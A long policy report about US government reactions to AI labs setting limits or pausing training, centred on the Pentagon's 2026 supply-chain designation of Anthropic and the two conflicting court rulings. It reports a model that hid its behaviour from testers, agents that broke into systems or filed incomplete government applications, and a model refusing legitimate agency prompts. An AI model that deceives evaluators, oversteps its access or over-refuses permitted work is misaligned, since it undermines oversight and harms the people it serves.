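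Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to MeriTalk (2026), a government technology news site. The accord has no legal force, but it marked a change from mid-September, when he had said the only safeguard the country needed was a strong and smart president.

On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal work on AI. He said it would ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", as quoted in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. Its vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the FTC, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Vice President Vance is a member and Sacks is an outside participant, according to the Hindustan Times.

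The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that this started a 120-day period that would end on 12 February 2027. The Force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, but it agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability".

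The last of these subjects matters for labs like the San Francisco one whose model hid its behaviour from testers. The report should at least cover the control of models, which was missing from CAISI's list of tasks. But the charter also asks the Force to consider the consequences of excessive regulation, so it could recommend either more regulation or less.

The Force's leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate late notification or "inadequate corrective action". Their first case involved Anthropic, whose agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. Clayton said the government had immediately told the company to help those affected, patch their systems and make sure it did not happen again. "The American people want to know the government is the cop on the beat," he said in a 17 October interview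 quoted by MeriTalk.

This approach could make some pauses safer for a lab. If its agents have broken into someone's system, halting the training run that produced them looks like corrective action, and continuing it might get the lab into more trouble than stopping. Clayton also said the Force was considering making incident reports mandatory, which would give officials more information about why a lab had stopped.

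This system is less suited to a lab that stops before anything has gone wrong. Michael's task is to build a channel for reporting breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other issues. A worrying test result might qualify as one of those other issues, but with a decision like Anthropic's in November, which had no incident behind it, the Force would have nothing to investigate. Clayton said he wanted the government to be informed at each step while "not holding people back from making these developments". That remark doesn't suggest he would ask other labs to match a halt.

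The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. A memorandum dated 13 October gives it six functions, including coordinating criminal and civil cases that involve AI, recommending enforcement priorities, and advising on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation" (National Law Review, 2026). The new task force also took over the work of the one the department had formed in January to challenge state AI laws.

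The memorandum ties all this to keeping America's lead in AI, which it says must be "safeguarded against compromise". It is about misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations and others who break the law. A lab that gives up part of the lead by pausing commits no offence, so prosecutors would have nothing to act on. The task force is more likely to matter to a paused lab if foreign hackers try to steal its unfinished model.

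### Whether any support went to a rival

The responses fall into the four types as follows.

| Response | To a lab's own halt | To calls for a joint slowdown | To the break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punish the lab | None of those above | Verbal attacks from Trump and Sacks | FTC and Senate probes, the Force's warning |
| Reward its rivals | None of those above | None of those above | None of those above |
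| Do nothing | Sacks and Kratsios | Trump's refusal of new rules | None of those above |
| Support restraint | Sacks, in words only | None of those above | The accord and the Force's reporting plans, in part |

None of these responses gave a rival a contract, a permit or computing power. An agency could still have done so elsewhere. Agencies seldom explain awards in speeches, some contracts are secret, and a September decision might not become public for months. Linking an award to the halt would also require evidence that the halt was a reason for it, such as a memo or an official's account.

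The 2026 pauses also caused the government little disruption. OpenAI's customers kept their existing models throughout, and 11 days is too short for most agencies to award a large contract. OpenAI began releasing Astra within weeks of its summer halt and was selling a newer version by December, so rivals had no lasting gap to fill.

The rivals had problems too. KTVU lists a break-in by Meta's Muse during a cybersecurity test and three by Google's Gemini, which Google disclosed in September. An official looking for a replacement would have struggled to find a large lab with a clean record. That might change if one lab stopped for a year over a danger its competitors said they had not seen.

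### What a Democratic Congress may change

Democrats won the House and the Senate on 3 November and will take control in January 2027. Before the election, Garekar found that congressional leaders said something should be done about AI but had no firm plan to do it. Some Democrats have since criticised the Force. Representative Lori Trahan said it lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or only good publicity.

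The new majorities will find it easier to investigate than to legislate. Trump can veto a bill, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both chambers, so a law that slowed all the labs would need many Republican votes. Democrats who want stronger safeguards may also disagree about whether to slow development.

Committee chairs, however, can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the president's agreement. They could call a paused lab's staff to describe what they had found, and ask its competitors whether they had run the same tests. Congress would then hear the lab's warning even if the White House dismissed it. Hawley will be in the minority, so he will probably need Democratic help to compel OpenAI to answer him.

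After the election, agencies that answer to Trump will still award federal contracts and issue most federal permits. But an agency that wanted to move work from a paused lab to a rival would have to consider that a hostile congressional committee might demand the emails behind the decision. Anthropic has said it will decide in January, when the new Congress begins, whether to extend its delay.

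## The Trump administration's dispute with Anthropic

In February and March 2026, the Trump administration told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's models and declared the company a supply chain risk, a legal finding that a supplier endangers national-security systems. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its model Claude for two purposes, but it had not stopped or slowed any training. When labs did pause later that year, the administration mostly didn't intervene. The dispute is the clearest case of the US government punishing an American lab for setting limits, and two federal courts have since disagreed about whether the government acted lawfully.

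### The frictions of 2025

Anthropic had been at odds with the administration for a year before the Pentagon dispute became public. In early 2025, Amodei opposed Trump's repeal of Biden's AI order. That spring, Republicans in Congress tried to attach a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to Trump's main budget bill. Anthropic lobbied against the moratorium, and in June Amodei called it "far too blunt an instrument" in the New York Times. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip it from the bill.

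In September 2025, Anthropic endorsed SB 53, California's frontier-model law, which requires developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents. The company also clashed with the administration over surveillance, because its terms of use hindered work for the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement.

Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, wrote in October that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state rules that he said was hurting start-ups. Amodei replied in a blog post, where he rejected "inaccurate claims" about the company and stressed how much it agreed with the administration, including with Vice President Vance. He also pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. This answers Sacks fairly well, since a rule that binds only large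 developers does little to keep small ones out.

Some of the hostility was partisan. Anthropic had hired several former Biden officials, and Amodei had urged associates to vote for Kamala Harris in 2024. Trump officials had these reasons to dislike the company before the Pentagon dispute began, so their later conduct does not clearly show how they treat an AI lab's restraint.

### The contract and the two limits

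The best account of the negotiations is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in which Judge Rita Lin set out mostly undisputed facts. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025, it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

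Military users had looser terms than the public. They could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a person directing it.

In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's new AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On weapons, the company said Claude was not reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could do. The weapons limit was therefore a judgement about what the model could safely do, much like the judgement a lab makes when it halts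 training.

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, not just Anthropic's. Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, kept exchanging draft terms by email. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier if it preferred one.

### The threats of February 2026

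Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said many other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies.

He also said the department might instead use the Defense Production Act, the law behind Biden's reporting rules, to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

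The first threat implied that Claude was too dangerous to keep in military systems, while the second implied that the military could not do without it. Lin later treated this contradiction as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage. Hegseth may have been listing every form of pressure he had. That is common in a hard negotiation, but it gives a court little reason to believe the security finding that followed. He never carried out the threat to use the Defense Production Act.

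On 26 February, Amodei said publicly that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. He threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company did not help with the transition.

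A little over an hour later, Hegseth directed his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and announced that no company doing business with the US military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have stopped a cloud provider with a defence contract from selling the lab computing power for its civilian work. That could have slowed the lab's training far more than losing a $200 million contract.

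Both men accused Anthropic of trying to strong-arm the military. Neither mentioned China or an AI race, so their posts are not evidence that officials were responding to lost competitiveness.

Several agencies began dropping Claude that day, including the General Services Administration, which runs much of the government's purchasing. The Treasury followed on 2 March. Hegseth made the formal determinations on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice of them on 4 March. That same day, Michael sent Amodei new contract wording with the comment, "I think we are very close here," but they did not reach a deal.

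### What the two laws allow

Hegseth used two statutes, which differ in whom they cover and the powers they give the government. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures*, a legal analysis, describes 10 U.S.C. 3252 as the narrower. Congress passed it in 2011 because it feared that foreign spies or other hostile groups would plant faults in military technology. It lets the Defense Secretary exclude a supplier from national-security systems, such as those that control weapons or handle intelligence, if an "adversary" might sabotage or otherwise subvert those systems.

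He must first consult procurement officials and find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure would be enough. He must also tell Congress which milder measures he considered. The law does not let him exclude a company from other agencies' work or forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with it.

The other statute, 41 U.S.C. 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and applies to purchasing across the federal government. It covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage a product, or otherwise manipulate it to deny its use or to disrupt or change how it works, at any stage from design through maintenance to retirement. An agency can exclude the supplier from its contracts and stop other contractors from using it as a subcontractor on the agency's work. The agency normally has to warn the supplier and hear its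 reply, but it may act first if national security makes the matter urgent.

*Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a supplier excluded by an agency under the 2018 act can petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, directly within 60 days. Anthropic therefore had to sue in two places. On 9 March, it challenged the 2018-act designation in the D.C. Circuit and everything else before Lin in San Francisco.

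Both statutes give officials the power to keep a supplier out. Neither provides money, chips or land for a rival.

### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's main argument is that elected officials should decide how the military fights. Congress sets the legal limits and the president commands within them. If a supplier adds its own limits, an unelected executive can block an operation that the law allows. Hegseth called this a "veto power". The argument applies even if Anthropic's two limits are reasonable, because a different supplier might object to a mission that most people would support.

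Such limits are also harder to manage for AI than for ordinary equipment, because a developer can train a model to refuse certain tasks, and the model may then mistakenly refuse lawful requests too. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to resolve the problem, but a soldier in combat might not have time to wait for a fix.

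As further examples, Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told the department at a December 2025 meeting to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits, and that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), from the conservative news site RedState, reports that Anthropic put press articles into the record identifying the operation as the January capture of Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use, and the record shows no attempt to stop it.

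The department can test a model before using it, but testers can find only the faults they think to look for. The department's lawyers said Anthropic might secretly train a future model to follow the company's own moral and policy judgements. They also argued that ordinary purchasing rules would not cover the use of Claude in products that other contractors sell to the military. An agency that honestly distrusts a supplier has good reason to want the supplier's software out of those products too.

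The weakest part of the case was Michael's warning that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had unrebutted evidence that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once it is running in the department's systems. The company also cannot see what users type. A new version is a separate model, which the department tests and approves before using it. In court, the government backed away from the remote-control claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands.

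That left distrust of the company and worry about future models. These are reasonable grounds for buying from another supplier, but they do not justify Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings between Anthropic and defence contractors. The government conceded that no statute authorised the ban.

### Two courts, two answers

Lin suspended the government's actions on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims on 27 August. She found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. Michael's own memo supported the finding of retaliation. He wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

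She also held that the designation did not fit the 2011 statute, which she read as aimed at covert sabotage, not at a company's open refusal of a contract term. Hegseth had also told Congress that no milder measure was available, but he had not discussed any.

Other officials' behaviour made the security finding harder to believe. After the designation, Anthropic briefed several agencies on Mythos, its newest model, and Amodei met senior White House officials in April to discuss working together on it. Lin saw no sign that the government considered Anthropic a saboteur.

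She wrote in her ruling that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI suppliers, and her March order had expressly allowed it to switch to others. She objected to the punishment and the way officials had imposed it.

The D.C. Circuit was more deferential. On 8 April, it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in the military's choice of AI suppliers during a war. At the hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested that distrust of the supplier and the unpredictability of AI might justify the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

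The same two judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September. Katsas's opinion depended on the meaning of the word "manipulate". Anthropic argued that Congress meant hidden or hostile interference, such as malicious code. Katsas held that a company manipulates a model's function when it deliberately trains the model to refuse certain tasks. According to RedState, he wrote that manipulation was therefore a "certainty" and not merely a risk.

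He accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority also rejected the company's claims about free speech and fair procedure.

| | Judge Lin, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
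| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does an openly stated limit count? | No | Yes, if the supplier builds it into the model |
| Did officials retaliate for speech? | Yes | No |
| Did Anthropic get a fair procedure? | No | Yes |
| Result | Designation and wider bans unlawful | Designation stands for Pentagon work |

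The courts' readings of the statutes are compatible, since the two laws use different words, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. Their findings on retaliation are harder to reconcile. Hegseth made both designations on the same day and in the same dispute, yet one court found that he was punishing speech and the other did not. Lin has the better case on motive, because the posts, the memo and the continuing negotiations all suggest retaliation. But a retaliatory motive wouldn't by itself show that Katsas misread the 2018 act.

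The two judgments also describe Claude differently. Lin called the military usage policy a purely contractual limit that Anthropic could not enforce technically. Katsas relied on the company's admission that it builds restrictions into the model. These descriptions can both be true, since a contract may forbid some uses that the model would carry out if asked, while training makes the model refuse other tasks. Katsas's argument depends much more on the trained refusals than on the contract.

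The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but Anthropic can still sell to the rest of the government. By September, the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

At the May hearing, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, an appointee of George H. W. Bush, called the Pentagon's conduct "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026). In her September dissent, she argued that a supplier's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not a supply chain risk under the act (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

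The wording of the act gives her some support. "Manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and maliciously adding unwanted functions, and courts often read a general word in light of the words around it. Katsas's reading is also so broad that a defence secretary could make the same finding about almost any major developer, since they all train their models to refuse some requests.

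Anthropic made a similar objection on 13 October, when it asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that presumptively reaches every government contractor, CNA reports. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance, according to Foretek (2026). That is hard to reconcile with the April order, in which the three judges said the petition raised "novel and difficult questions", quoted in NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

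The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and Katsas's reading stands until the court acts.

### What carries over to a pause

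Anthropic kept developing models throughout the dispute and announced Mythos about a month after the designations. If a lab halted training, the Pentagon would have less reason to punish it, since the lab's existing models would stay available on the same terms.

How a lab announces a pause could matter more. If Lin is right, officials might have settled the contract dispute quietly had Anthropic not argued its case in public. A lab that stops training and says little would then run less risk than one that also criticises the government or calls for new laws. But many labs would pause partly to warn people, which they could not do quietly.

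Whether the D.C. Circuit's reasoning could apply to a pause depends on what the lab stops doing. Suppose the San Francisco lab, whose new model hid its behaviour from testers, also supplies an older model to the Pentagon.

If the lab only halts training, its existing model works as before. The Pentagon would have to argue that failing to build a new model manipulates the existing one. Katsas's opinion gives that argument little support, because it concerned restrictions that Anthropic had built into Claude.

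Halting updates is a harder case. Models like Claude do not receive small repairs as ordinary software does, so after a halt the Pentagon would keep the old model and get no replacement. Leaving a product unchanged does not seem like manipulating it. But the act's definition mentions maintenance, and the government would have a better argument if the lab had promised new versions or security fixes. A court that defers to the Pentagon's predictions about risk might accept that argument.

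A lab that withdraws a model already in use is the most exposed. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models "shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A sudden withdrawal could do the same harm, and under his reading, having acted for safety would not help the lab. A lab could shut off a model on its own servers overnight. If the model ran in the Pentagon's own systems, a lab with no remote access, like Anthropic, could only refuse to renew the contract or ask the department to remove the model.

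The September ruling does not settle that case, though. The majority relied on trained refusals and an unresolved contract dispute. A lab that gave notice, followed its contract and helped the Pentagon switch would have a good argument that it had not manipulated anything, and it would probably win under Henderson's reading.

The lab might face more legal risk after the pause than during it. If it resumed work and supplied a safer model that refused more requests, it would be doing almost exactly what Katsas described.

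Excluding the lab would also be a poor way to make it resume training, because the government would lose a supplier without gaining a new model. The Defense Production Act looks better suited to that aim. An order to keep supplying an existing model would be fairly close to what Hegseth threatened, but an order to finish training a new one would be more doubtful, because federal rules under the act let a company reject an order for an item it does not supply.

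An agency's easiest course would be to let the paused lab's contract expire and sign with a rival. The agency would not need either statute to do this, and neither court has said that an agency must keep buying from a particular lab. The lab could claim retaliation if the agency was punishing it for its public statements, but that would be hard to prove without evidence as plain as Hegseth's posts.

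## Where government work went when a developer held back

After a government agency signs with a rival AI supplier, it still has to get the new model onto its networks and rebuild the tools that depended on the old one. These steps take longer than signing the contract, so a lab that pauses training for three months over safety might be training again before its replacement is in use.

The US government has faced a similar situation at least three times: with the hydrogen bomb after 1949, with Google's withdrawal from Project Maven in 2018, and with the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic in 2026. In each case the government wanted work that someone was reluctant to do, though none of the cases involved a halt in training.

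### How an agency replaces a supplier

The Pentagon often already has a contract with the replacement. In July 2025 it signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a Congressional Research Service briefing, describes the four contracts as a way to speed up military use of AI. The department doesn't have to spend the full amount on any of them. If it stops ordering from one company, it can order more from another without holding a new competition, as long as the work falls within the second company's contract.

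That condition mattered in 2026, when OpenAI's contract covered only unclassified work, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI strikes deal with Pentagon following Claude blacklisting*. Anthropic had reached the classified networks first, through a partnership with Palantir, which makes data-analysis software for the military.

A model needs separate approval to run on classified networks, which the Pentagon grades by "impact level". Breaking Defense (2026) explains that Level 6 networks handle secret data and that Level 7 is a semi-official term for more sensitive ones. Officials also have to recertify a working system when its model is replaced. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, estimated in Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) that this could take 12 to 18 months. That is longer than any pause a lab has announced, although the Pentagon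 later claimed to have moved most of its classified work in about six months.

Agencies also have to give users and contractors time to change over. On 6 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed "as soon as practical", and within 180 days at most, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Contracting officers had 30 days to notify vendors, and contractors had 180 days to certify that they had complied. A unit could ask to keep Claude for mission-critical work if there was no viable alternative to it. Franklin Turner, a procurement lawyer quoted in Financial Express's *Anthropic can still be used by Trump's Pentagon*, expected "a flurry of waiver requests". He thought most vendors would find it very hard to certify that nothing from Anthropic remained in their supply chains.

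The hardest part of replacing a model is redoing the work that people have built around it. Palantir's Maven Smart System, a platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting, used many prompts and automated workflows that its developers had made with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Palantir had to switch to another model and rebuild parts of the software. Elsewhere in the Pentagon, staff faced losing agents they had built to search large amounts of data, and some went back to searching by hand in Excel. Military Times also found people delaying the change on purpose. One federal agency's chief information officer planned to go slowly, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline.

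These costs give an agency a further reason not to replace a supplier that has merely stopped training.

### The hydrogen bomb, 1949 to 1954

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, sooner than most American officials expected. Some scientists and politicians wanted to respond by building a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, asked its General Advisory Committee for advice. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, chaired this panel of scientists and engineers.

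At the end of October, all eight members present advised against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. Six of them thought the United States should never build one. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, suggested inviting other countries to join in a pledge not to develop it. The committee also recommended making more ordinary atomic bombs, including smaller ones for battlefield use. It opposed the crash programme even though it thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years.

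President Truman decided the other way on 31 January 1950 and told the commission to continue work on the hydrogen bomb. His reasoning was close to what this report calls race framing, with the Soviet Union in China's place. When his advisers told him the Soviets could build one too, he reportedly replied that the United States had no choice.

The work stayed at Los Alamos at first rather than going to a new supplier. Oppenheimer had not been director there since 1945, and the laboratory had never refused to do it. Physics held up the hydrogen bomb in 1950, because the design its supporters favoured did not work. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found one that did in early 1951, and Oppenheimer and most of his committee then dropped their opposition to developing it.

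Teller still thought Los Alamos was moving too slowly, and he campaigned for a second weapons laboratory. The advisory committee objected that a second laboratory would draw scarce scientists away from Los Alamos. But the Air Force was willing to sponsor a laboratory of its own, and the commission gave way. The new laboratory opened at Livermore, California, in September 1952.

Two months later, on 1 November, the United States tested its first full-scale hydrogen device in the Pacific. Los Alamos had built it, so Livermore did not help the country get its first hydrogen bomb sooner. Livermore's first two nuclear tests, in 1953, produced very little energy, and the first left part of its steel tower standing. Its first hydrogen device, tested in 1954, gave roughly a tenth of the expected yield. The laboratory's work later improved, and by 1960 the Navy's Polaris missiles carried a Livermore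 warhead.

Livermore is the best historical example of a government backing a developer because it promised to go faster. But the Atomic Energy Commission added Livermore while keeping Los Alamos, which is different from taking work away from a cautious supplier. If the commission had relied on Livermore alone, the United States would have had the hydrogen bomb later.

The commission suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance in December 1953, four years after his 1949 advice, and voted four to one in June 1954 not to restore it. The original charges included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb, but the commission's majority based its final decision on his character and his past associations with Communists. Personal enemies had also helped to bring the case, so it's hard to say how much his advice contributed to the outcome. He was a consultant by then, so removing him didn't move any work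 to anyone else. The Energy Department cancelled the 1954 decision in 2022 because of flaws in the process.

The government owned the bomb and paid for both Los Alamos and its competitor, Livermore, so it could create the second lab by an administrative decision. The government does not own the leading AI models. An essay in War on the Rocks points out that AI executives answer to investors and shareholders and make money by distributing their products widely, whereas nuclear-armed states keep custody of their weapons. But an official today doesn't have to found a rival lab, because several already exist.

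### Project Maven, 2018 to 2026

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used machine learning to pick out vehicles, people and other objects in drone video. The military was collecting far more footage than its analysts could watch. Google supplied software and expertise as a subcontractor. When its employees found out, thousands signed a letter asking the company to leave "the business of war", and about a dozen resigned.

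On 1 June 2018, Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. It kept working until then, so the Pentagon had nine months to find someone else. Within a week Google published AI principles that ruled out work on weapons and on surveillance that violated international norms. In October it dropped out of the competition for a military cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit those principles.

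Other companies took on the work. By the end of 2019 Palantir and Anduril, a young defence company, had joined Project Maven, and Amazon and Microsoft supplied services as subcontractors. Palantir gained the most in the long run. In 2024 the Army gave it a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, which later became the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence.

That success shows that the programme survived losing one of the world's strongest AI companies, and that a small contract can be worth more to the next supplier than it was to the one that left. But the success doesn't show that Google's immediate replacements were as good as Google, because the work changed from labelling objects in video to, by 2024, combining many kinds of data and helping commanders choose targets.

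Google's critics described its decision much as officials would describe a pause, if the prediction is right. In March 2019, General Joseph Dunford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told senators that Google's work in China indirectly benefited the Chinese military. Trump posted that Google was helping China and its military but not the United States. That July, the investor Peter Thiel called the company's conduct "seemingly treasonous" and wanted the FBI and CIA to investigate. Thiel had co-founded Palantir, which stood to gain if the Pentagon stopped trusting Google.

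Yet the government did not punish Google in any lasting way. Less than two weeks after his post, Trump met Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and said Pichai was committed to the American military. In December 2022 the Pentagon gave Google a share of a new cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. Google removed the pledges about weapons and surveillance from its principles in February 2025 and received its $200 million contract that July.

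The officials who attacked Google mostly complained that it turned down Pentagon work while doing business in China. A lab that does no business in China would be less exposed to that complaint. But the episode shows how easily an official can portray a company's refusal as helping an adversary, even when the contract is small and other companies are ready to take it.

### What OpenAI agreed to in February 2026

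On 27 February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply models for classified Pentagon networks. Trump and Hegseth moved to exclude Anthropic the same day for refusing two military uses. No competitor gained as quickly in any other case, but the talks had begun before the exclusion. Sam Altman told employees that afternoon that a deal was taking shape. According to Tom's Hardware, he had earlier written to staff that OpenAI shared Anthropic's limits and wanted to calm the dispute.

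OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) rules out using the company's technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The first two limits are close to those over which Anthropic had lost its place.

OpenAI and Anthropic differed mostly in how they wrote and enforced their limits. OpenAI accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes", which Anthropic had refused. One sentence in its contract forbids the model to direct autonomous weapons independently, but only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI relies on technical controls for the rest. It runs the model only in the cloud, operates its own safety software, and involves staff with security clearances. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the weapon itself, which the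 agreement does not provide.

Critics could reasonably worry that the Pentagon might later loosen its own policy. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it signed. The published wording supports this for the policy on autonomous weapons by giving its date, but it also refers to use "consistent with applicable law", which a government lawyer might read as whatever law applies at the time of use.

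Three days after the agreement, OpenAI and the Pentagon amended it to ban deliberately tracking or monitoring Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. The Pentagon confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. OpenAI repeated its three limits in principles it published in July, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

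The work therefore went to OpenAI, which still claimed to set limits. This is a milder result than the prediction that a less cautious company would take the lead. OpenAI also told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk, and asked it to offer every lab the same terms. About 70 OpenAI employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic.

Harris and Cho relay reports that users also uninstalled ChatGPT in protest, while Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store the day after the exclusion. A lab that receives redirected support may therefore lose some customers, though a burst of app downloads is weak evidence of a lasting change in revenue.

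### The other firms

By 1 May eight companies had agreements with the Pentagon to put AI on its classified networks: OpenAI, Google, SpaceX (which owns xAI), Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Oracle and Reflection, a start-up that makes open models. The War Department's announcement gives the permitted purpose as "lawful operational use". Only some of the eight already had contracts, and a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that others were still settling the details. The list therefore shows which companies the Pentagon wanted to use, not how much work each had received.

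Several of these companies supply chips or cloud services and would not replace Claude directly. The list also looks too long to be explained by retaliation alone. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic, because the model's maker might have fallen behind the frontier. He was defending his own department's policy, but the argument is sound, and the Pentagon might well have added suppliers in 2026 without any dispute.

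OpenAI's deal is more likely than the others to have been redirected support. The Pentagon was about to lose its only model on classified networks, which many of its staff thought was the best available, and it signed with OpenAI the same day. The agreements with Microsoft and Nvidia could just as easily have been made because the Pentagon wanted more than one supplier.

### How completely Claude left

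On 10 September Michael said that about 90 per cent of classified work had been moved off Anthropic's products, and that the work on Maven had moved "months ago". Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that Michael expected to finish by the end of the month. On 5 October a department official told the BBC that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. That was a little over seven months after Hegseth's announcement and about a month past the deadline.

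MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* gives a different account. People familiar with the department told the BBC that staff had still been using Claude the week before, in intelligence work and in operations against Iran. They also said it was embedded in Maven, which is hard to reconcile with what Michael said in September. Some units may have kept access under exemptions after Palantir moved its main software. Some of the BBC's sources were anonymous, but Michael had a reason to make the change sound easy, and the official announced the end of Claude's use only after the BBC had asked about it.

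Even in November, Michael did not deny all Pentagon use of Claude. Asked on television whether the Pentagon used it at all, he answered, "Not for sort of war activities" and not for things that Anthropic refused to do (Freedom Bunker, *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

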